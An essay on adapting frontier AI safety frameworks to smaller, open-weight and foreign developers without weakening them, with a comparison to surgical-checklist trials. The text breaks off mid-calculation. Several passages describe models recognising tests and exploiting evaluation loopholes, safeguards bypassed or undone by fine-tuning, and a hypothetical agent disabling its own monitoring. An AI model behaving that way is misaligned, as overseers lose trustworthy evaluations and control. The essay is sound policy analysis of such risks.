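# Adapting AI safety protocols to different developers and countries without weakening them

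## What a safety protocol contains and where it is used

An AI safety protocol, usually called a safety framework, is a written plan in which an AI developer sets out how it will look for severe risks in a model, what it will do to reduce them, and when it will stop. These risks include a model guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or helping attackers shut down a power grid. The plan mostly doesn't cover ordinary faults such as wrong answers.

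A handful of large AI laboratories wrote the earliest frameworks for their own use. They had staff who could design a biology test, computers to run it on, and models that stayed on their own servers. Smaller firms, companies that give their models away, testing contractors and developers under other governments now use the same kind of plan, or face calls to adopt one. Some of them cannot carry out the steps as written and have to change them. A change that looks like a sensible way to save resources can remove the part that provided the protection.

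### One model, from training to release

The parts of a safety protocol are easiest to see by following a single model through one. METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, has drafted a fill-in-the-blanks framework for developers whose models are less advanced than the leading ones. The *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is an illustration rather than a recommendation, but it is specific enough to follow step by step.

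The developer starts with risk identification, working out how its model could lead to catastrophe and what capabilities the model would need in each case. The three most common dangers in the published frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) are help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. For each danger, the developer sets a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses "systemic risk tiers" instead of capability thresholds.

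The next step is evaluation, which in METR's template starts with public benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. One suggested benchmark is ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, on which human experts score 79% and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 57.4%. The developer sets its own limit for each benchmark, well below such scores. If the model stays under every limit and nobody has specially trained it on chemical or biological data, the developer may treat it as safe with respect to catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the developer moves on to more expensive measures. For example, testers might give non-experts harmless tasks that draw on the same skills as weapon-making, and compare their performance with and without the model.

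A low score on a capability test means little unless testers have tried hard to bring out the most the model can do, an effort called elicitation. In METR's template, elicitation includes fine-tuning the model (training it further on new examples), even towards harmful tasks, searching for the best prompts, connecting it to tools, and running several copies as a team. Testers should try what a malicious person would try if he had the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. To rule out a capability, they look for a task that any model with that capability could almost certainly do, and show that this model still fails at it after full elicitation. This has become harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety, reported that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous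 ability could go undetected.

The developer then compares the result with the threshold. Tests can be wrong, and models improve after testing as people find better prompts and tools for them, so a sensible developer leaves a safety margin between the measured result and the threshold. Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks real danger, repeated runs differ by 5 points, and better tools might later add 10. A model that scores 50 does not pass, because its score could reach 65. Under METR's template, the developer sets its screening scores low for this kind of reason. The developer must also repeat the full evaluation every six months, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) of the last one it evaluated.

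If the developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it needs safeguards, meaning measures that reduce harm from a model's use or behaviour. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, or filter the model's inputs and outputs. It also needs to secure the model's weights, because someone who steals them can run the model without the filters. The template requires stronger security for more dangerous capabilities. A model that could assist with chemical or biological weapons needs protection against most criminal groups and insiders, while one that could automate AI research needs protection against the top-priority operations of state hackers. Developers combine several safeguards because each one can fail. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had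 ten attempts.

Under the template, the developer writes up what the model robustly cannot do and how much more training would be safe, and submits this to an internal committee and an outside organisation, which make the final decision. The developer does not release the model until it has confirmed that its security matches the model's capabilities. If it cannot confirm this within four weeks of starting the evaluation, it halts further frontier development until it can.

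After release, the developer can monitor requests, outputs and sometimes the model's intermediate reasoning, and block or log what looks dangerous. If something dangerous gets through, incident response involves containing the harm, finding the cause, telling those who need to know, and correcting the framework. This is often the least developed part of a written protocol. It has no heading of its own among the nine common elements that METR lists, and Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that even leading firms often had no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents.

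### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul, where Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, which include Amazon, Samsung, Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep its risks below those thresholds.

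Four more companies joined later, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The remaining two were IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for on-device AI.

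There is little sign that the number of companies has grown since. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which an expert panel graded on evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers nine leading developers, four of which still had no published framework: Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The count would be higher if it included research institutes, since Shanghai AI Laboratory has its own framework, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied to recent models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

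The documents have changed much more than their number has. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy went from version 2.2 in May 2025 to version 3.0 in February 2026, and later to 3.4. SB 53, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), so the frameworks are no longer purely voluntary for those firms.

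### The conditions in which developers use them

The signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) agreed that risk assessments should consider the context in which a company develops and deploys its model. In this sense, a development context means the conditions under which someone uses a protocol: the developer's size and skills, how it releases models, its infrastructure, its legal system and its users' languages.

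The frameworks fit large laboratories best. These laboratories have specialists, computing power and full access to their own models' weights, but they may have no one able to overrule them. The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked a genuinely independent audit or clear decision authority. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives.

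A small developer may have thirty engineers and no biologist. Such a firm would find it demanding to run a trial with human volunteers or to train its own model towards the worst behaviour it can produce. METR's solution is to start with inexpensive tests and use the full measures only if needed. The firm may also have no regulator overseeing it. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, sees the law's exemption of smaller companies as a merit, and the Seoul commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Both limits make sense while small firms build weak models. But the number of employees is a poor guide to danger, since a small firm can start from a powerful model that someone else has released.

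Such a model is usually open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters. Its developer cannot take most of the later steps in the sequence above. It cannot see or filter requests to copies that run on other people's computers, and it cannot recall the model when something goes wrong. Safeguards inside the model do not hold up well either. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to remove harmful knowledge, though keeping that material out of the training data seems to last better. They estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The release decision therefore has to provide much of the protection that would otherwise come from monitoring. A developer can make that decision less drastic by releasing the model in stages, as Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported of the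 Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September 2026.

A firm that fine-tunes another company's model changes the model that the original developer tested. The firm may have the weights but not the training data or the original test records, and if it works through the other company's online service, it does not have the weights either. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. A firm that trains a general model on biological sequences for a pharmaceutical client would immediately break one of the conditions in METR's template, regardless of the model's benchmark scores.

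An outside test contractor is one kind of independent evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests models or reviews safety practice. It tends to have the expertise to test a model but not enough access. If it gets only a few days of queries through an ordinary user interface, it cannot fine-tune the model and so cannot meet the standard of elicitation that METR describes. It may run the tests on its own machines, where the barriers between the model and the internet differ from those at the laboratory. It cannot stop a release unless the framework gives it a say in the decision.

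A developer may also work under another legal system. The Seoul text allows for input on thresholds from "home governments", those of the countries where the companies are headquartered, so two signatories could set different thresholds and both meet their commitments. In China, DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024 that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), strongly resemble the international ones. China also has a national AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026. In an analysis of version 2.0, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted closer attention to open-source models and argued that China still needed to build a highly effective evaluation system. A Chinese developer may thus have a regulator and common rules but too few outside evaluators. Its users may also write in languages that a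 borrowed safety test was not designed to cover.

These contexts overlap. DeepSeek releases open weights under Chinese law, and a small start-up can fine-tune a foreign model while also hiring a contractor.

### Adapting a protocol and weakening it

Any argument about changing a protocol depends on separating the purpose of a step from how a developer carries it out. An objective is the safety result that part of the protocol exists to produce, such as preventing the theft of model weights. A measure is an action taken to achieve it, such as multi-factor authentication. Adaptation is a deliberate change to a protocol to suit a development context. For example, a small developer that cannot build a secure data centre might rent space in one and pay specialists to try to break in, which changes the measures but keeps the objective. Building its own data centre is then an adjustable element,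 a part that the developer can replace or scale while still meeting the objective. A fixed element is a part that the developer cannot change without losing the objective.

Non-compliance is simpler than adaptation because the protocol stays the same and the developer does not follow it. Mistral and Zhipu, for example, agreed in Seoul to publish frameworks by early 2025 but had not published them, or adapted anything, by June 2026.

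Weakening a protocol means lowering its objective, which can be hard to distinguish from adapting it to a developer's context. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Such a condition lowers the objective, because the pause was meant to hold back a dangerous model until safeguards existed, and a pledge that lapses when a rival moves ahead no longer ensures that. This is true even if, as a company could argue, competition is part of its context and pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival.

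The Seoul signatories may revise their approaches if they publish the revisions and their reasons. Under METR's template, a committee approves each update at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the developer keeps a public log. Outsiders can then see what changed and who approved it, but not whether the new version protects people as well as the old one. Determining that requires an equivalence check, which tests whether an adapted protocol or a new model is at least as safe as a stated reference.

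The original protocol is often an unreliable standard for comparison too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of the twelve published frameworks, found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of twenty organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Showing that an adapted protocol is as safe as the original means little if nobody has shown that the original works. So a developer that wants to adapt a protocol has to work out which parts it may change and how anyone would know that the result still works.

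## How to tell a fixed element from an adjustable one

Whether a part of a protocol is fixed or adjustable depends on what the part is for. That can be hard to work out, because developers often don't explain why they include a step. Engineers in older industries set out their reasons in a document called a safety case.

### Taking a step apart

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could write one for an advanced AI model. The safety case would have objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those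 arguments, and a scope, which includes the assumptions the case depends on. It covers one system, unlike a safety framework, which covers all of a company's models. It also has to explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable, not just show that the developer followed it. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

The same division works on a single step, such as a filter that reads a model's answers before users see them. Its objective is to keep instructions for weapons away from users. Its assumptions are that every answer passes through the developer's servers and that the filter understands the answer's language. The evidence might be a test in which hired attackers tried to get past it. If users write in a language the test didn't cover, the test is little evidence that the filter works for them. If the developer releases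 the weights, answers no longer pass through its servers, and the filter protects nobody even if the developer installs it exactly as written. So a developer can lose safety by copying a protocol word for word as well as by changing it.

A measure is adjustable if another measure meets the same objective under the local assumptions and the developer has evidence that it does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes substitutions of this kind between stages of the company's own work. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Once a model has wider access, the company relies more on the model's trained tendency to act as intended and on controls in the surrounding system. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can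 do and reach.

Which elements are fixed depends largely on how broadly the developer states its objective. Keeping the weights secret is an objective for the security team, but it is also a means of keeping dangerous abilities away from malicious people, which is itself a means of preventing mass deaths. An objective as narrow as "use multi-factor authentication" leaves the developer nothing to change, while one as broad as "avoid catastrophe" lets it change anything, since nobody can check whether a particular change made a catastrophe more likely. The most useful objective is the broadest one whose result someone can still check. "A well-funded criminal group cannot copy the weights" is about right, because the developer can pay a team of specialists to try.

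One measure can also serve several objectives. Suppose a firm keeps records of what users ask its model. A local privacy law leads it to delete them and train the model to refuse more requests instead. The refusals may block dangerous requests as effectively as the old system did. But investigators also used the records to trace incidents, and testers used them to find what their tests had missed. The firm has lost both of these uses, probably without noticing.

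Some safety engineers doubt that AI developers are using safety cases properly. Feakins and colleagues argue that most safety cases proposed for AI defend a finished model by citing tests that found nothing wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because test flights didn't crash. They also warn of "paper safety", where writing the safety case becomes a bureaucratic way to confirm a decision. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

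Safety that exists only on paper is a particular danger in adaptation, because a firm that drops a step to save money can easily write a tidy justification afterwards. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 contain a partial remedy. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must respond. The guidelines are still at an early stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards, and leave out deployment.

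Safety cases also go out of date. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how hard it is to keep one current as the model changes and new test results arrive, and concludes that the most advanced systems will need automated tools that don't exist yet. A small firm could hardly keep a full safety case current, but it can use the method without one. For a single changed step, a page with the objective, the assumptions and the evidence would do, as long as someone rereads it whenever the model or its use changes.

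### Four parts of a protocol

Applied to four central parts of a protocol, the method gives roughly this division.

| Part | Objective | What a developer can change | What it has to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Stronger safeguards start before the model can do severe harm | The test that shows how close the model is | The level of harm that counts as too much |
| Evaluation | The developer finds out whether the model has crossed the threshold | Staff, tools and types of test | The accepted chance of missing a dangerous ability |
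| Weight security | Attackers of a stated strength cannot copy the weights | Who runs the data centre and how they protect it | The strength of attacker to plan for, given what the model can do |
| Authority to halt | Someone stops a dangerous run or release in time | Whether a committee, an officer, an outsider or a machine does it | The power to stop without permission from those who want to continue |

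**Threshold.** OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for models that could open new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Neither definition depends on who built the model. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case treats a risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The figure is only an illustration, but a firm of any size in any country could use it.

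Many thresholds have no clear basis. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, examined the first version of Anthropic's framework and found no rigorous justification for its specific numbers. Without knowing why a number was chosen, nobody can show that a different one would protect people equally well. Until someone can, a developer that borrows the threshold should change it only to make safeguards start earlier. A developer might argue for starting them later because its country tightly controls laboratory supplies, so a novice there could do less damage with the same model, but that argument holds only if the developer can also keep the model inside the country.

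Some parts of a test have to change when the model's use changes. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should match the mix and length of the tasks a model meets in real deployment. A firm that borrows ten-minute tests for an agent that will work all night therefore has to lengthen the tasks to keep the tests' objective the same.

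**Weight security.** Less public detail is available on this element. The blogger Goryachev reports that OpenAI encrypted the weights of its Astra model more strongly and moved the model into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools. A smaller firm can achieve a similar result with rented facilities, but the strength of the attackers it plans for has to depend on what its model can do. Thieves might pay less attention to an obscure firm while its model is unremarkable. But if a small firm and a large one hold equally capable models, a sensible thief will target the less secure firm, so the weaker security determines how well that capability is protected. For an open-weight developer, this objective ends at release because the weights are then public.

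**Authority to halt.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that pages the company's safety, security and research teams when monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under the later guidelines, 卜 reports, training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. Each senior leader who reviews a safety case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can also veto the run. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report. The switch is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research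 team building its own.

A firm with thirty employees cannot copy the committees and may have nobody awake to answer an alert at night. It can set its system to pause immediately until someone checks the alert, which is both cheaper and stricter than a night shift. It can give the veto to one person whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, or to an outsider by contract. The 30-minute limit is also adjustable, but it has to stay shorter than the time in which serious harm could happen. If an agent can copy a customer's database in two minutes, a firm of any size needs a shorter limit.

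### When a budget line is a safety setting

The number of times testers run a test can determine whether the test works at all. Yet it looks like the most adjustable part of a protocol, because it depends on the budget and doesn't seem like a matter of principle.

Suppose an AI agent switches off its own monitoring in 2% of runs, and that each run is independent. The chance that testers see no failures in *n* runs is 0.98 to the power of *n*. A large laboratory that runs the test 200 times has a 1.8% chance of missing the problem. A small firm with a tenth of the budget runs it 20 times and has a 67% chance of missing it. Both may truthfully report that they ran the same test and found no failures. If the small firm then releases the agent and customers give it 10,000 tasks a day, the agent will switch off its monitoring about 200 times a day.

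The firm should therefore fix the error rate first and work out the number of runs from it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, it needs enough runs to bring the chance of missing it down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

A test needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that happens in 2% of runs. A 99% chance takes 228 runs, and a failure that happens in only 0.2% of runs takes about 1,500 for a 95% chance. The objective includes how rare a failure the test must be able to find, which depends on how bad the failure would be. A firm can still save money by stopping as soon as it sees one failure, since it then knows it has a problem, or by sharing the cost of the tests with other firms.

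A firm can run only 20 tests and claim less. Twenty tests without a failure rule out, at the 95% confidence level, only failure rates above about 14%. If the firm says so openly and lets a few supervised users try the model, it has adapted the protocol honestly, but a full release based on the same 20 tests would weaken the protocol.

A smaller developer may even need more runs than a large laboratory. If the software that grades the runs detects only 80% of failures, perhaps because the agent works in a language the software handles badly, the detected failure rate drops from 2% to 1.6% and the developer needs 186 runs instead of 149.

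All this assumes that the runs are independent, but often they are not. Suppose the 200 runs consist of 20 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and the model either always fails in a given scenario or never does. The repeats then add nothing, and the chance of missing the problem goes back up to 67%. In a milder case, 4% of scenarios can trigger the failure, and the model fails half the time in those. The overall failure rate is still 2%, but the chance of missing the problem with the same 200 runs is about 44%. Running 200 different scenarios once each avoids this, provided they resemble what the model will meet in use.

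More runs don't fix a flaw that all of them share. If the model recognises the test and behaves well because of it, a thousand runs will mislead the testers just as 20 would. Attackers also make the figures too optimistic, because they search for the scenario that fails and then reuse it. The calculation gives the minimum number of runs that could be enough for an ordinary, accidental failure. Comparing the failure rates of two protocols usually takes many more.

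### Whether effort should follow size or risk

Small developers have a reasonable complaint about cost. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that this kind of overhead will make it harder for new firms to enter the market. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accepts something like the small firms' view in his proposal for an American standards body. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the body would test every frontier-class model, open or closed and from any country, but would exempt start-ups and academic systems.

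The 20% figure is weaker support for this than it appears, because a firm that uses a tenth as much computing power pays a tenth as much for monitoring. Costs that stay the same at any size, such as a trial with human volunteers, a biologist's salary or the writing of a safety case, fall harder on small firms. They are also the easiest costs to share. Buhl and colleagues suggest common templates and industry guidance to make safety cases cheaper, and several firms could share one testing contractor.

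The main argument against scaling protection to a firm's size is that most of the people at risk are outside the firm. A pathogen made with a model's help is no less deadly because the model's developer has only thirty employees. The best reply is that small firms mostly have weak models, so size is an easily checked proxy for risk. Exempting small firms saves regulators' time for the firms that matter most and keeps a handful of companies from controlling the whole field. But size is a poor guide to risk when a start-up builds on someone else's powerful model, and a rule could avoid this problem by exempting weak models instead of small firms. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, regard capability as a sensible basis for regulation, but add that even a less advanced model could become unacceptably risky if someone enhanced it enough.

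Scaling effort to risk is easier to defend in principle. British safety regulation does this by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that the person responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. How much money the firm has does not affect this judgment.

The difficulty is knowing the size of the risk. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, doubts that anyone can get well-grounded numbers for something like AI help with biological weapons until models exist that clearly pose the danger. Extreme harms are also hard to measure because risk usually combines probability with severity. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to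 be infinite. Every developer's risk would then be infinite too, so the calculation could not be used to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by measuring capability in stages, as in METR's template, where the results of cheap early tests determine whether a firm needs the expensive ones. Developers can then match their effort to the risk without quantifying it exactly. A firm's size can still properly affect how it reaches the required result and who helps it pay.

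### Prescribed steps or required results

Even if measures can vary while objectives stay fixed, rules need not name only the result and leave the steps to developers. Buhl and colleagues compare specifying steps with specifying results, without favoring either. Specific steps are public, quick to check and usually cheaper to follow, but they can go out of date, and developers have little reason to do better than the list. A required result leaves room for new methods, but a regulator has to judge long technical arguments that the public may never see, and will sometimes approve a bad one.

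The paper lists six conditions that favour required results: experts can't yet say which steps work, rules are slow to change, developers know more than regulators, the possible harm is great, there are only a few developers to review, and those developers can afford the work. According to the paper, most of these probably hold for the leading laboratories. The last two fail for small firms and for the thousands of businesses that modify other people's models. By these criteria, a plain list of steps would often work best for the developers who most want flexibility.

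A required result can also be too vague to be useful, and a regulator needs the expertise to recognise whether a developer has achieved it. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 newsletter, complained that the American government was in effect deciding which models companies could release, although nobody, including the government, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Most staff at the government's own centre for AI standards were reportedly under orders to stop work at the time.

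The best argument against a list is that each item depends on assumptions about the developer. A small open-weight developer could install the output filter that a list requires, pass an inspection and protect nobody. For a related reason, Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards. They think it would destroy the flexibility that justifies safety cases. As a compromise, Karnofsky wants developers to publish imperfect commitments early and revise them often, as they do with their products, and he would judge them partly on how often they revise. This favours writing down specific steps now, as long as someone can change them within months.

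The most workable arrangement is probably a list of default steps that firms may depart from. A firm without specialists follows the list, and a firm that wants to do something else has to show that its substitute meets the same objective. The EU's code of practice also allows alternatives. Each step should come with its assumptions. For example, the entry for output filters should say that they work only where all outputs pass through the developer's servers. The list should also state what counts as good evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI wants international standards to include shared definitions of high-quality evidence and agreed baselines for the rigour of safeguards, partly because countries differ in technical capacity. OpenAI has a commercial interest in a single set of rules, but its suggestion fits this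 analysis because a country could choose its own measures and still hold them to the same standard of proof.

### Knowing enough to make the change

Someone who replaces a step has to know what it was for, but the people who most often need to change a protocol are poorly placed to know this. Williams and colleagues call a firm that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's model a downstream developer. Such a firm has only partial knowledge of the model, so it can damage a safeguard without knowing it was there. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets accidentally weakened models' safety training. The original developer knows the model much better, but it cannot foresee everything that thousands of customers will do with it.

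Even cheap modifications to a finished model can matter a great deal. Williams and colleagues report 2023 research on techniques for improving finished models, such as giving them tools or better prompts. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Under METR's template, a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers a new evaluation. If gains like these count towards that increase, a small firm could pass the trigger with an afternoon's work and a modest bill, without realising it.

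The original developer could help by passing on its assumptions along with the model. The sample safety case in Buhl and colleagues' paper allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools and for a stated amount of further training, and requires a new safety case once those allowances run out. A downstream developer that received such a statement could check whether it was still within the limits, even if it knew nothing else about the tests. But a limit on training would miss some problems, since very little fine-tuning can undo some safeguards. The statement would also have to list the safeguards the original developer relied on and include a test for each that the downstream developer could rerun after every change. Original developers may be reluctant to share these tests, since a detailed test can also show an attacker a safeguard's weaknesses.

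Where the information isn't available, the cautious rule is to keep any step whose purpose the firm cannot explain. A small developer could fairly object that this would tie it to steps that may be pointless, which a richer company chose without recording why. It can still add its own protections and ask what a step is for. If the original developer can't say either, that is a good reason to test the step before deciding whether to drop it. Williams and colleagues expect that regulators will need to make original developers guard against risky modifications, because those developers have the knowledge and the money. They would put duties directly on downstream firms only where those firms can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Firms that modify open-weight models will sometimes be able to do so.

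## What happened when other industries adapted safety protocols

Over the past twenty years, hospitals have copied safety protocols from one another, often across borders, as AI developers are now starting to do. Researchers have counted deaths and infections before and after hospitals adopted these protocols, and the later results mostly show smaller improvements than the first ones.

### A checklist that halved deaths in eight hospitals

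The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team checks, for instance, that it has the right patient, that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the last hour, and that no sponge is missing. Team members also introduce themselves by name and role.

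Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to a district hospital in Ifakara, Tanzania. The hospitals translated the checklist where necessary and fitted it to their own routines. Each had a local leader, support from management and a full-time data collector, and the researchers visited every site and told each hospital where its care was deficient. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, the share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of their operation fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications fell in both rich and poor countries, but deaths fell clearly only in the poorer ones. The drop from 0.9% to 0.6% in the four hospitals in richer countries could have been chance.

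Governments acted on this quickly. Britain's health service started a national programme within weeks, and from July 2010 Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital's checklist with three months after it, excluding the three months immediately before and after its introduction. It found no significant change in deaths or complications.

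| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| How the checklist arrived | Pilot programme with training and visits | Ministry reporting rule, with no required team training |

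Ontario's rates start lower partly because about 60% of its operations were day cases, which are safer. That doesn't explain why they barely moved.

### Why Ontario saw so little

Lucian Leape, a former surgeon who wrote the editorial published with the Ontario study, blamed the way hospitals introduced the checklist. In AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he said Ontario had mistaken the checklist for something simple. In his view, its purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for the patient, which requires changing how surgeons treat nurses, and a ministry can't do that by announcement. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but often a nurse in the same operating room recorded this. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where the checklist was compulsory but staff fully completed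 it in only 39% of operations.

Some evidence supports Leape's view. In *Is WHO’s surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019), a debate in the BMJ, Haynes and Atul Gawande pointed to Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a carefully supported programme. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% in hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, but did not fall in the others.

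But hospitals that finish a long voluntary programme are probably better run than those that drop out, and might have improved anyway. David Urbach and Justin Dimick made this objection in the same debate, and added that South Carolina as a whole showed no effect. The Dutch hospital's results show how such comparisons can mislead. Patients whose teams completed the checklist had far lower odds of dying than patients before its introduction, while those whose teams skipped it had higher odds. Skipping the checklist is unlikely to have raised the odds that much by itself, because teams tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

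In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals used some kind of special intervention or educational programme for the checklist. Training has not guaranteed results elsewhere either. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 checklist studies, includes an American study of 6,935 patients in which staff had team training, monitoring and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery halved, but overall deaths went from 0.9% to 1.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

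Urbach himself thinks the checklist never worked as well as people thought. His team replied to critics in Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, that before-and-after studies are notorious for exaggerating benefits. Staff may do better because they know someone is watching. Many items on the list had also been standard practice for years, and the claimed effect was larger than the combined effect of the individual items. Haynes and colleagues had anticipated some of this. Their study lasted less than a year, too short for a general improvement in surgery to halve deaths, and the result held when they removed any one hospital from the analysis. It also made no difference whether an observer was in the operating room, although staff who had no observer still knew about the study.

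The Ontario study also used a before-and-after design, but its critics can't easily object to this, because surgery tends to get safer over time, which would have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

Gawande had a further objection, which Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change* reports: the study may have had too few operations, too few complex cases and too short a wait. Whether 200,000 operations are too few depends on the size of the benefit. To match the original result, Ontario's death rate would have had to fall to about 0.38%. The study's 95% confidence interval puts the odds of death after the checklist at between 0.80 and 1.03 times the odds before, which leaves no room for a halving. But it does leave room for a fall of 10% or 15%. The number of operations needed in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 0.71% to 0.65% is roughly

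n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0071 × 0.9929 + 0.0065 × 0.9935) / (0.0071 − 0.0065)² ≈ 294,000

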